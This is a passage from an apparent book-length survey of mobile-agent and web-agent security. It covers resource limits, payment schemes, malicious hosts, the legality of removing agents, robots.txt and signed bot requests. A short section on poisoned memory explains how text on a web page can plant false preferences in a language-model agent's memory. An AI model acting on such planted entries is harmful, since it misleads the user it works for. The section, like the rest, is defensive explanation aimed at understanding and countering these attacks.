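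The limit applies to each agent separately. Twenty agents with this limit could together demand two full processors, so a host with one processor must either admit fewer agents or limit them as a group.

Nomads, the mobile-agent system from Bradshaw's institute, had a virtual machine called Aroma that could cap how fast an agent read from and wrote to the disk or network, how many bytes it transferred in all, and what share of the processor it received. An administrator or another program could change these caps while the agent ran. Because the group had written the virtual machine itself, the caps worked on unmodified Java programs, but hosts had to install a non-standard virtual machine.

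Bradshaw and colleagues used this ability in their coalition scenario. When an agent starts flooding a system, a guard detects the unusual demand, caps the agent at 25 per cent of the resource and tries to contact an administrator. If it cannot reach one, it lowers the cap to 10 per cent.

An invented example shows what the second step can achieve. Suppose the flooding agent has been sending 1,000 messages a second, which is all the network can carry. The receiving server can handle 400 a second, and other agents need 200 of those. A cap of 25 per cent still lets the flooding agent send 250 a second, so 450 arrive in total and the server falls further behind. At 10 per cent it sends 100, the total is 300, and the server recovers. If the administrator takes ten minutes to return, the agent will have sent 60,000 messages at the lower cap and 150,000 at the higher one.

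Slowing the agent is a sensible response because the guard cannot distinguish an attack from an honest agent with an urgent job, and the honest agent can still finish, though late. But an attacker can exploit this response by tricking an honest agent into sending a burst of messages so that the guard slows it down. Whether the host may lawfully slow or remove an agent is a separate question.

### Buying processor time

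A cap limits each agent but does not determine which goes first when several need the same processor. Jonathan Bredin, David Kotz and Daniela Rus of Dartmouth proposed charging agents for what they use. As Gray and colleagues describe the plan, a user gives each agent a fixed amount of electronic cash, which it uses to pay hosts and must share with any child agents it creates. When the money runs out, the agent returns home, where the user's machine either gives it more or terminates it. Hosts can spend their earnings on journeys for their own users' agents.

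This limits the agent that keeps creating two children, even if the machines it visits do not trust one another. If it starts with 1,000 units and running any agent costs at least one, the whole family can never exceed 1,000 agents. Hosts need to trust only the banks that issue the currency and that prevent anyone from spending the same unit twice. Hosts can also set prices to reflect their priorities, for example by charging more during working hours. When memory is expensive, an agent can choose a method that needs less of it.

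In a version that the Dartmouth group and others analysed later, a host divides its processor in proportion to the agents' bids. An agent that bids $p_i$ receives the share

$$s_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

If three agents bid 6, 3 and 1, they receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the processor's time. A job that needs 30 seconds of processor time would take 50 seconds at the largest share and 300 at the smallest. John could pay more for an urgent errand and less for one that can wait until morning.

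In 1998 most of this was still a plan. Gray and colleagues knew of little implementation work on electronic cash in any mobile-agent project, and nobody had settled how hosts should set prices or how agents should respond to them. A high bid shows only that someone is willing to pay, so an attacker with enough money could legitimately buy most of a processor's time, although the host would earn something from it. Parts of the idea are now common commercial practice. Amazon, for example, has sold spare server capacity at fluctuating prices since 2009.

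### Containers and small virtual machines

In 2008, Linux gained control groups, which gave hosts the operating-system support that the Dartmouth group had wanted. A control group is a set of processes, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, measures and limits their combined use of resources. New processes automatically join their parent's group, so an agent cannot get around the limits by starting more of them. A container combines a control group with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. Hosts now rely much more on these tools than on sandboxes inside a programming language. Java permanently disabled its own sandbox mechanism, the security manager, in 2025.

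A host limits processor time with two numbers, the time a group may use and the length of the period, both in microseconds. A setting of 50,000 and 100,000 gives the group 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half of one processor. Once the group has used its share, the kernel pauses it until the next period begins. If the group exceeds its memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills one or more of its processes. Other settings limit disk operations per second and the number of processes. These limits deal with the tight loop, the memory attack and the disk attack that D'Agents did not solve. Linux has separate tools for limiting network traffic.

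A strict limit can greatly delay short jobs. If a job may run for only 10 milliseconds in every 100 and needs 30 milliseconds of processor time, it runs for 10, waits for 90, runs for 10, waits for 90 again, and runs for the last 10, finishing after 210 milliseconds. With a full token bucket, it would have finished in 30. Newer versions of Linux let a group of processes save some unused time for such bursts.

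All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let an agent escape its container. A host can instead run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, can start such a machine in about an eighth of a second and adds less than five megabytes of memory overhead for each. It limits disk and network traffic with token buckets. This overhead is low enough that a host can give each task a new machine and delete it afterwards.

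Choosing the limits is still difficult for agents that use language models. A coding agent's container may do almost nothing while it waits for the model to reply, then need several gigabytes of memory to run a test suite. Suppose each agent normally uses 1 gigabyte and occasionally needs 8, and the host has 64. If the host reserves 8 gigabytes for each agent, it can take only eight agents. If it admits 20, they normally use 20 gigabytes, and six can run their tests at the same time, for a total of 62. A seventh would raise the total to 69, which is more than the host has, so some of the work would have to stop.

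The consequences are often milder than in Telescript. The model usually runs on a different machine, so the agent keeps running when the kernel kills the tests. It can then read the error message and run fewer tests at a time. It can also repeat the same command and fail again, which is one reason to limit its spending too.

### Budgets for language-model agents

Much of such an agent's computing happens on the servers of the company that runs the model. It is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads or writes. These are unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. A budget can limit tokens, money or the number of steps. Claude Code, for example, can stop an unattended run after a set number of turns or once it has spent a set dollar amount.

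A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending, because later steps cost more. In a simple agent, the model reads the whole history again at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens to the history, the total that the model reads in $n$ steps is

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{kn(n+1)}{2}.$$

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history every time, it reads 2.55 million tokens over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100, so doubling the number of steps costs about four times as much. Companies often charge less for text the model has already read, and some agents shorten their history as they go, but a long task can still cost far more per step than a short one.

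An agent can exceed even a limit in dollars if its program checks the total only between calls to the model. Suppose the agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget. If the next call costs 40 cents, it finishes at $5.30. If ten copies share the budget and all check it at the same moment, their total can reach $8.90. The program can prevent both overruns by setting aside the highest possible cost of each call before making it. Telescript avoided the overrun from copies by making an agent divide its allowance with them.

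These budgets protect whoever pays for the model but do little for a host. An agent can spend a few cents writing a short script that then runs for days or sends a million requests, so the host needs its own limits on the script.

### A known worst case

A host does not have to trust an agent to be protected by an enforced cap on its resources. Suppose a university department admits ten agents to a server and limits each to 5 per cent of the processor and 1 gigabyte of memory. As long as the limits hold, the agents can take at most half the processor and 10 gigabytes of memory, even if all ten are malicious. The department can decide in advance whether it can spare that much. Other users of the server get the same protection, even if they do not know the agents exist.

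But an agent's consumption is a poor measure of the harm it can do. The softbot that Weld and Etzioni imagined could delete irreplaceable documents in a fraction of a second, whereas a legitimate program that compiles software may keep a processor busy for an hour. Sending John's card number to a thief takes one short message. A guard that looks for floods would not detect it, and a cap of 10 per cent would delay it by a moment at most, so stopping it would require a rule about access.

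A limit can also cause harm if it takes effect at a bad time. If a host destroys John's agent after the agent has paid for the camera but before it has sent him the receipt, the host is safe, but John has lost $400 and does not know which shop has his money.

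## Protecting the agent's state, and what a host owes the agent it runs

The receipt that John lost was part of his agent's state, along with his price limit and the quotes the agent had collected. While the agent runs on a shop's machine, the shop can read and change all of this, and the agent carries any changes to the next shop.

An agent altered by one host can harm the next host as well as the user. *Security for Mobile Agents*, by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, gives the example of an agent that collects security data. A trusted computer sends it to an untrusted machine, where it lists the running programs and returns with the list. The agent stores the addresses of both machines. If the untrusted machine swaps the addresses and restarts the agent's program, the agent goes to the trusted computer, lists what is running there and takes the list back to the untrusted machine. The author's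 signature on the code is still valid because the untrusted machine changed only the agent's state.

If John's agent stores the fact that he would pay $400, he will not want to send it to shops that can read that number.

### State appraisal

D'Agents penalised every agent that had passed through an untrusted machine, even if nobody there had tampered with it. In 1996 Farmer and his colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed examining the agent's state instead.

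In their method, state appraisal, the agent's author and its user each write a function that takes the agent's current state and returns the privileges it may request. They sign these functions together with the code, so no host can alter them unnoticed. Each new host runs the functions when the agent arrives and then applies its own policy. If $A(s)$ and $U(s)$ are the privileges that the author's and user's functions allow in state $s$, and $H$ is what the host allows, the agent can get at most

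$$A(s) \cap U(s) \cap H.$$

Telescript's permits also let an agent do only what everyone allowed. Here, though, what an agent may do depends on what has happened to it since it left its home host.

Suppose John's function lets the agent read catalogues in any state, but lets it place an order only if the quantity is one and the price is at most $400. If a shop changes the quantity to 100, the agent can still read the next shop's catalogue but cannot order anything. This also protects the next shop from a false order. Farmer and colleagues describe an airline that raises the number of seats an agent will reserve with a competitor from two to 100. The competitor then turns away real customers because it believes the flight is full.

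Values that never change, such as the quantity, do not strictly need a function, because John can sign them before the agent leaves. Appraisal is more useful for values that must change during the journey, but it is less reliable there. If a shop raises a rival's stored quote from $340 to $390, both numbers are plausible, so the agent passes. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its guide to mobile-agent security that even the method's developers thought it might not always be possible to tell normal results from deceptive ones. A dishonest author could also supply a function that approves everything, so the host still needs its own limits.

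### The malicious host problem

A malicious host is one that reads, alters or discards the agent it is running. John's side of the problem is harder than the shop's, because the shop controls the machine and the agent is only data that the machine processes.

Farmer and colleagues considered whether a user could first check that a host's interpreter, the program that runs agents, is genuine. The host is unlikely to let a stranger log in and inspect its memory. A checking program on the host's machine might not be genuine either. Test agents would probably miss tampering that takes effect only in rare but important cases. The user usually can't judge from the agent's answer whether the host ran it properly, because a user who already knew the right answer would have had no reason to send the agent.

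An agent's secrets are also at risk on the host's machine. An agent cannot use an encrypted card number on a shop's machine unless something there decrypts it, and then, as Farmer and colleagues put it, "Someone will peek." They therefore expected a travel agent program to reserve a flight and leave the customer to pay separately. NIST suggests a similar division, in which a mobile agent browses and a program on the user's own machine, or another trusted machine, completes the sale. A shop that copies or destroys the browsing agent can then disrupt the shopping, but it does not obtain the customer's card number.

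The agent should also be on a neutral host when it chooses between shops. A shop running the agent could skip the agent's program ahead to the instruction to buy there, even if the shop cannot forge a quote.

The agent could avoid much of this by returning home after every visit and leaving its results there. One tour of $n$ shops takes $n+1$ moves, whereas returning each time takes $2n$, so visiting 25 shops would take 50 moves instead of 26. No shop could read or change another's quote, but John would still have to trust each shop with his price limit if the agent needed it there.

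### Traces, encrypted functions and short-lived secrets

*Protecting Mobile Agents through Tracing* (Vigna, 1997) proposed execution tracing as one way to let an agent keep travelling. As NIST describes it, the host keeps a log of the statements the agent executed and signs those that depended on information from the host. When the agent leaves, the host hands over a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that would not match if the host later edited the log. If John becomes suspicious, he can ask for the log and check whether the agent's program, given the same information, would have behaved as recorded.

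Suppose the agent arrives with a best quote of $340 and the shop offers $360. If the host runs the agent honestly, it keeps the $340 quote. If the agent returns with $360 as its best quote, replaying the log exposes the change. Replay can't show whether $360 was an honest price, but the shop signed the offer and cannot easily deny making it.

Hosts have to store many logs, which can be long, and nobody checks them unless something seems wrong. Later work addressed this checking. *Certificates for Mobile Code Security* (Tan and Moreau, 2002) added a trusted server that verifies traces for the machine that launched the agent, which would suit a handheld that is often offline. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) adapted tracing to compare an agent's state with the state an honest host would have produced.

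Tracing detects tampering but keeps nothing secret. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed computing with encrypted functions, so that a host could run a program without learning what it calculates. Suppose John privately counts each day he has to wait for delivery as a cost of $3, and adds $5 for the trouble of being at home. For a wait of $x$ days, his function is $f(x) = 3x + 5$. He uses an encryption method $E$ that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting them. The agent carries only $E(3)$ and $E(5)$. A shop that delivers in ten days calculates

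$$10 \cdot E(3) + E(5) = E(35),$$

where the operations on the left are the encrypted versions of multiplication and addition. John decrypts the result and gets 35. The shop never learns how he weighs a delay.

But the agent cannot use the 35 at the shop either, because nobody there can read it. The method suits an agent that gathers results for later, but does little for one that must decide on the spot. In the 1990s the researchers also lacked a method for arbitrary functions. Craig Gentry found one in 2009, though it is still far slower than ordinary computing. Encryption does not stop a host from deleting the agent or running it repeatedly. If the hidden function produces John's digital signature, a shop that cannot find the key might still use the function to sign an order John never wanted, unless his limits are built into it.

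An earlier scheme hid an agent's data and algorithms with the help of a trusted third party. Tate and Xu (2003), in *Mobile Agent Security Through Multi-Agent Cryptographic Protocols*, replaced that party with several cooperating agents.

Hohl had also suggested the more modest aim of hiding the agent's secrets only for as long as they matter. The user scrambles the program so thoroughly that the agent expires before a host can understand it. If John's price limit expires in ten minutes, a shop that works it out in an hour gains nothing. NIST's main objection is that nobody knows how to calculate the minimum time a host would need, so John cannot tell whether his limit is safe for ten minutes.

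### Three shops and a chain of signatures

The quotes an agent has already collected are easier to protect, because the agent does not need to read them again until it gets home. In an early scheme, the agent sealed each quote with a secret key and then destroyed the key. The scheme failed if a dishonest shop copied the unused keys while the agent was there, because that shop or a partner could later forge the quotes collected after that visit. In *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998) had the hosts sign the quotes with their own keys, which the agent never carries.

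Suppose the agent visits shops A, B and C, which quote $380, $340 and $360. Each shop encrypts its price $p_i$ and a random number $r_i$ with John's public key, so that only John can read them. Without the random number, a rival could encrypt every likely price itself and look for a match. The shop then signs an entry

$$E_i = \text{Sign}_i\big(\text{Enc}(p_i, r_i),\; h(E_{i-1}, n_i)\big),$$

where $h$ is a hash function, $E_{i-1}$ is the previous entry and $n_i$ is the name of the next stop. John's own machine makes the starting entry. A's entry names B as the next stop. B's entry contains a fingerprint of A's and names C, and C's contains a fingerprint of B's and names John's machine.

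C would sell more cameras if its rivals' quotes disappeared. It cannot alter B's entry, because it does not have B's signing key. If it deletes B's entry and attaches its own to A's, John's machine will detect that A sent the agent to B but the next entry came from C.

C can get round this if A helps. When the agent reaches C, A signs a new entry that names C as the next stop. C deletes B's entry and A's old one, then attaches its own quote to the new one. John receives a chain in which every signature and fingerprint is correct. He sees $380 from A and $360 from C, and pays $20 more than B would have charged. A and C could also quote $405 and $399 instead, since A is writing a new entry anyway and C has not yet quoted. John would then pay $59 more than B's price, which is still within his limit.

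NIST says the scheme prevents hosts from colluding to change entries without breaking the chain. That holds as long as an honest shop's later entry remains to reveal the change, but A and C have removed everything between them. John would notice that B's entry was missing if he had told the agent in advance to visit B, but he has no list to check if the agent finds shops as it goes. Cryptographers later had neighbouring hosts countersign entries, so two colluders are no longer enough, though a larger group might still succeed.

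Signatures cannot stop a host from deleting the whole agent. Oey, Warnier and Brazier, in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, call this problem unsolvable, but they explain that if each host signs a record of where it sent the agent, the user can follow the records to the last host that received it and avoid that host in future. This deters a shop that wants repeat business, but it does not recover the lost quotes, and it may not distinguish a dishonest shop from one whose machine crashed.

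### May a host slow or remove a stranger's agent?

Even an honest administrator may need to interfere with an agent. In Bradshaw's coalition scenario, the guard slowed an agent that was flooding a server. Would it be lawful to slow a stranger's agent in this way?

Brazier, Oskamp, Schellekens and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, examined this question under Dutch law in *Are mobile agents outlawed processes?* (2003). If the administrator and the user have a contract, its terms govern. The group concentrated on cases without one.

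Dutch criminal law treats a computer as a physical object, so intentionally and wrongfully stopping it from functioning counts as damaging it. This includes erasing a crucial part of its operating system but not erasing a single document, which is protected separately as data. The Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to criminalise the intentional "damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression" of computer data "without right". A running agent is a process and not simply data, but Brazier and colleagues assume that terminating a process always involves removing or altering data, and that similar considerations apply.

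This assumption gives the user a legal interest in the integrity of the process, meaning that nobody should wrongfully stop or alter the running agent. The question then becomes whether the administrator acts "without right". The administrator owns the machine or works for its owner, and an owner may generally remove what is on it. But the administrator let the agent start running and may have led its user to expect that it could finish.

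Brazier and colleagues looked to two court cases for guidance. In one, XS4ALL, a Dutch internet provider, argued that because it owned its computers, it could demand that a company stop sending commercial e-mail to its subscribers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2002, because an e-mail service by its nature lets the public write to subscribers, and e-mail was becoming important to society. Brazier and colleagues inferred that ownership alone might not justify removing an agent, especially from a service open to the public. An administrator might need a further reason, such as keeping the system working.

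In the United States, eBay sued Bidder's Edge, a company whose robots copied auction listings, and the court sided with eBay in 2000. American law does not bind Dutch courts, but the group used the case to identify facts that might matter. eBay had told Bidder's Edge to stop, and the robots were using capacity that eBay could have used itself, even though they had not crowded out anyone else.

The outcome of the group's resulting test depends on whether the host stated its conditions in a form the agent or its user could recognise, whether the agent broke them, what harm the host faces, how severe its response is, and how important the service is to the public. The host should respond proportionately, using the mildest measure that works. It might give the agent less processor time, reduce its permissions, move it into a sandbox, or send it to another machine. It could also return the agent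 to its user with its last saved state. It should kill the agent only if no milder measure would work. Brazier and colleagues also want the host to record what it did and why.

The obvious objection to this test is based on the host's property rights. A host that promised John nothing could have refused to admit his agent, so it is not clear why admitting the agent should oblige the host to justify removing it. The objection became stronger in 2004, when the Dutch Supreme Court overturned the XS4ALL decision and held that the provider could in principle rely on its property right to forbid the e-mails. The case for letting an agent stay seems weaker than the case for letting a message pass through to a subscriber, because the agent occupies the host's memory and processor.

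The property right is a less convincing guide to how the host may remove the agent. Refusing John's agent does him little harm, because he can send it elsewhere. Killing it at the wrong moment can harm him far more, as it did when he lost his receipt. White's shopping agent stored five variables, and sending those home would be almost no burden on the shop. It seems reasonable to let the host decide whether the agent stays, but to expect the host to return the agent's state when it can do so safely. In an emergency, such as a flood of messages that slowing has failed to stop, even the group's test would allow the host to kill the agent at once.

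Slowing an agent is also easier to defend under the Convention's wording than killing it. An agent limited to a tenth of the processor still has all its data, though the delay could ruin an urgent task such as bidding in an auction.

The test gives a host a list of factors but no firm answer, and Brazier and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. They hoped associations of administrators would collect experience and turn it into guidelines. They also warned against using technical barriers in place of stated conditions. eBay had blocked some of the internet addresses Bidder's Edge used, and Bidder's Edge got around the block by going through other machines. A robot's operator might read such a block as a complete ban or as a ban on those addresses only. The group wanted a protocol in which the host states its conditions and the agent acknowledges receiving them.

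Contracts now settle many of these cases. A company that rents a cloud server for its agents agrees to terms on when the provider may suspend service.

### From bare essentials to social services

A host can return an agent's state only if it can capture that state. Bradshaw and colleagues described a broader scheme of four levels of service that an environment could provide to its agents. The bare essentials let an agent run and communicate. Life-support services help it survive for a long time, for example by saving its state and moving it before a machine shuts down. Legal services use policies to monitor and enforce rights and obligations. Social services help agents avoid trouble and do what they have promised.

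The levels make the legal test more concrete. Suppose a host has to shut down while John's agent is waiting for a price cut. If the host provides only the bare essentials, the agent is lost. A host with life support can stop the agent mid-calculation, save the exact point it had reached and resume it on another machine. The Aroma virtual machine could do this, but standard Java could not, so an ordinary Java host could at best return the agent to the last point at which its program had saved its work. Legal services could keep the agent within its budget and hold the host to the resources it had agreed to supply. The "enabler" that sends status reports for an agent is a social service.

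A host that receives a stranger's agent for free has little reason to offer all of these levels. Life support uses storage, and someone has to write and maintain social services. A host that charges for an agent's stay has more reason to offer them, because the user has paid for the agent to finish.

### Poisoned memory

Most language-model agents do not travel, but many now keep their state for much longer than White's shopping agent did. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic expanded the memory features of their assistants, so what a user says in one conversation can affect later ones. An agent might remember John's shoe size, his preferred shops and how it solved a problem last month.

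Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory store. The agent reads a web page or e-mail containing text meant to influence it, and saves part of that text as a fact or as its user's wish. Suppose a web page leads John's agent to record that he always prefers one shop. Nothing looks wrong during the visit, but weeks later the agent passes over a cheaper camera because of a preference John never expressed.

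The result resembles the corrupted agents that Farmer and colleagues described, but their malicious host had to control the machine that ran the agent, while here a website only has to supply text that the agent reads and keeps. Signing the finished memory offers little protection, because the agent's own software wrote the false entry and would sign it like any other.

A better defence is to record where each entry came from, and to let only John's messages change his preferences or spending limits. A program outside the model should do the recording, for the same reason that the checks in *NOMOS* do not rely on the model's account of events. Tracing an entry to its source becomes difficult when the agent summarises several sources in one sentence, because the entry may then combine John's words with a shop's.

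State appraisal also helps here. Before a purchase, ordinary code can compare the remembered price limit with the one John approved and stop if someone has changed $400 to $4,000. The code cannot verify a remembered preference for a certain shop, because it is plausible either that John has that preference or that he doesn't. If John discovers the problem, he can restore an earlier copy of the memory, but he loses the genuine entries the agent has added since then.

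### Credentials and attestation

Stored credentials are the most dangerous part of many agents' state. They include passwords, login cookies and the keys that programs use to reach other services. Farmer and colleagues' advice not to have agents carry credentials still applies on a trustworthy machine if a web page might hijack the agent. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's login for code repositories outside the sandbox where the agent works. A separate program checks the agent's requests and adds the login to those it permits.

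A hijacked agent then cannot reveal the login, but it can still misuse the login through requests the separate program allows. Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce the damage. If John gives his agent a credential that lasts an hour and permits one purchase of up to $400, a thief who obtains it the next day cannot use it.

Protecting state from the machine's operator still requires hardware support. Oey and colleagues thought trusted hardware could in principle offer the most protection, but they turned to software methods because they could not expect every host on an open network to have it. One example is the Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip that can produce a fingerprint of a computer's software to show whether someone has modified it. Such hardware is now more common. Microsoft has required this chip for Windows 11 since 2021, and the large cloud companies rent out machines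 whose processors can encrypt a program's memory and provide evidence of what software is running.

This vouching is called remote attestation. Before John's software sends any state, it sends the machine a random number. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that its manufacturer has certified. John's software checks the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches that of the program it expects. If both checks pass, it sends the state, encrypted so that only that program can read it. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old reply.

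Attestation overcomes one of the obstacles on Farmer and colleagues' list, since John no longer has to trust the host to report which program is running. He has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the physical security of the building instead. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker with access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from current server processors. A dishonest host could use such a key to falsely prove that it was running a particular program.

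Even a sound attestation covers only the program. The host can still switch the machine off, and a genuine copy of John's agent will load a poisoned memory just as it would a clean one.

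## The view that the host's permission decides

A website's owner cannot sandbox John's agent or inspect its state, because the agent runs somewhere else, but the owner can refuse its requests. Many owners hold that this choice is theirs alone, and that John's agent may therefore use a shop's site only if the shop accepts agents.

People who hold this view start from ownership. An online camera shop pays for its server and for every page it sends, and it opened the site to sell cameras, not to supply data to anyone who asks. The shop is also responsible to its customers, who have trusted it with their addresses and card details. If an agent obtains those details, the customers will complain to the shop, not to the agent's provider.

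The shop is also the only party that sees the total load. An agent that keeps to Koster's old limit of one page a minute fetches 1,440 pages a day, which is harmless. If a thousand people each run one, the shop has to serve nearly 17 pages a second around the clock, even though every agent keeps to the limit.

Finally, the shop often cannot tell who is visiting. Agents now act for millions of people, but according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a website's server can detect only intermediaries that hide them. If an agent logs in with John's password, the shop does not know whether John or a thief sent it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports the company's view that websites bear the burden of almost every problem it lists. Cloudflare sells websites tools for managing bots, so it has a commercial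 reason to stress this burden. Amazon also worries about control, complaining in a petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* that the ruling for Perplexity "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems.

### Good manners and a text file

Koster's guidelines of 1993 already gave hosts a veto. If a robot upset someone, Koster wanted its author to keep it away from that person's site and not lecture them about the value of the project. He also asked authors to consider whether they needed a robot, to test it on their own servers first, and to suspend it when they went away for the weekend. He thought running one every two months was probably too often. He also didn't want robots to submit queries to search forms, which would rule out most of the work of comparing prices.

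But hosts had no standard way to tell robots to keep out until 30 June 1994, when most of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed on one. A host would put a file called robots.txt at a fixed place on its server, and robots would read it to learn which pages to avoid. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) explains that some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests, while others had wandered into near-endless trees of pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. A speed limit alone would not have been enough, because a slower robot would still have cast the vote.

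The document describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody", but it spread anyway. Koster (1994) announced the standard three days after the agreement and reported that most robots in operation already used the file or would soon. There were few robots at the time, and their authors knew one another. Koster wrote the next year that there was considerable public pressure to comply.

An imaginary camera shop might use this file:

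```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /basket/
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: PriceBot
Disallow: /
```

In 2019, 25 years after the agreement, robots.txt still had no official specification, and Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) notes that developers had come to interpret it somewhat differently. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a specification in 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It sets out how a crawler should read the file.

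The crawler first looks for a group of rules under its own name. PriceBot finds one, and since the single slash covers every page, it fetches no pages. A crawler called IndexBot finds no such group, so it uses the one marked with an asterisk. It then checks which rules match the start of the address and follows the longest of them. The address `/search?q=camera` matches only `/search`, so IndexBot may not fetch it. The address `/search/help` matches a "disallow" rule of 7 characters and an "allow" rule of 12, so IndexBot may fetch it. A crawler may also fetch any address that no rule in its group matches, so IndexBot may fetch `/cameras/`.

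A host can easily permit more than it intends. Suppose the shop adds a group for IndexBot with a single rule against `/staff/`. IndexBot now follows that group instead of the general one, so the shop has opened its basket and search pages to IndexBot.

If the server replies that it has no robots.txt file, a crawler may treat this as consent to fetch everything, which makes the web a "democracy" in Bradshaw's sense. If the server fails with an error instead, the crawler must assume that the host forbids everything, though it may drop this assumption after a long outage, such as 30 days. A crawler may also reuse its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to work.

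### Does the file bind an agent that works for one person?

RFC 9309 states that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization." Koster and colleagues tell hosts to protect private pages with a real security measure, such as a password, and warn that listing a private page in robots.txt tells everyone where it is. In the terms Bradshaw's group used, the file contains norms rather than policies.

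The sentence in the standard is about what the file can prevent, so it does not make ignoring the file acceptable. A visitor who has read a "staff only" sign knows that the shopkeeper wants customers to stay out, even though the sign does not lock the door.

A better argument for ignoring the file is that John's agent is not a crawler. The standard's example of a crawler is a search engine's program that follows link after link to build an index. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page John has clicked on. Google and Perplexity use this reasoning in their documentation for website owners, where they explain that their programs generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the page.

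The argument works well if John gives his agent the address of one page. It is weaker if he asks for the cheapest camera and the agent picks 25 shops to search, because the agent then chooses the pages. Such an agent is close to the personal robot that Koster did not want anyone to distribute.

David Eichmann, who built an early web robot at the University of Houston – Clear Lake, proposed separate rules in *Ethical Web Agents* (1994) for "service agents", which build something like a public index, and "user agents", which work for one person. A service agent should respect the constraints that server operators place on it. His list for user agents doesn't include this rule, though it does require moderation. Both lists require that a host can trace the agent, either to its operator or to its user. Under these rules, John's agent has no stated duty to obey robots.txt, but it must not hide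 whom it works for.

Eichmann doubted that anyone could stop agents from spreading. He thought they were so useful that people would run them even if the agents had to imitate human visitors to avoid detection.

### Whether robots comply

The best measurements concern crawlers more than shopping agents. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 40 days of logs from the websites of their own institution, Duke University. They changed the robots.txt files in controlled experiments and observed 130 self-declared bots and many anonymous ones. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds, including the crawlers that supply AI search tools, rarely checked the file.

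The file therefore seems to work worst for hosts that set the strictest rules. But these results come from one university, and the bots supplied their own names. If an impostor calls itself IndexBot and ignores the rules, the real IndexBot will appear to have ignored them.

Some hosts have trouble stating their wishes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists lacked the knowledge or the control over their sites to use them. The 1994 document already described part of this problem, which is that only a server's administrator can edit the file. An artist whose portfolio is on a hosting company's server may depend on that company to refuse robots.

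### Proving who sent a request

A host that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to be able to tell them apart. The user-agent string is a poor guide because the sender writes it. A program can give the name of Google's crawler or of an ordinary browser, and the server cannot tell from the string whether the name is true. Even an honest agent may have to use the name of the browser it operates so that pages display properly, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

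Hosts therefore also look at the internet address a request comes from. But a cloud company may rent the same address to different customers at different times. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, notes that blocking an address also blocks its other users, possibly permanently, and that those users get no explanation. A bot that moves to a new address loses its reputation.

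An agent could instead share a secret password with each site, but this soon becomes unmanageable, since a thousand agents and a million sites would need a billion passwords. Digital signatures would require only one published key per agent, or a thousand in all.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for such signatures. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024. If the provider of John's agent uses it, a visit to a shop goes like this:

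1. The provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at an address on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software puts together a short text $m$. This contains the shop's domain name, the address of the provider's public key, the times at which the signature was made and will expire, a fingerprint of the key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
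3. The software uses the private key $sk$ to calculate the signature $\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(m)$ and sends it with the request, along with the details the shop needs to rebuild $m$.
4. The shop's server fetches the public key $pk$ from the provider's address and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The server rebuilds $m$ from the request it received and calculates $\text{Verify}_{pk}(m, \sigma)$. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed detail or signed with a different key.

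The server must also check that the key belongs to the address in the request. Suppose a scraper publishes a key on its own site, and the shop's server stores it. If the server looks up keys by fingerprint alone, the scraper can sign a request with that key but give Google's address, and the server will attribute the visit to Google.

A signature like this one covers the shop's name but not the page, so someone who copies it can use it for any request to that shop until it expires. Encrypted connections hide it from most outsiders, but not from an intermediary that handles the decrypted traffic. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. For more protection, they recommend that agents also sign the type of request and the page's address. Even then, the signature covers the content the agent sends, such as the number of cameras in an order, only if the agent adds and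 signs a fingerprint of that content.

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that the shop has agreed to the visit. A provider with a bad reputation can publish a new key at a new address and start again. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want hosts to recognise them. A shop that blocks only known offenders will therefore miss those that return under a new identity. To keep them out, it has to refuse every agent it does not already know, which Bradshaw calls "tyranny".

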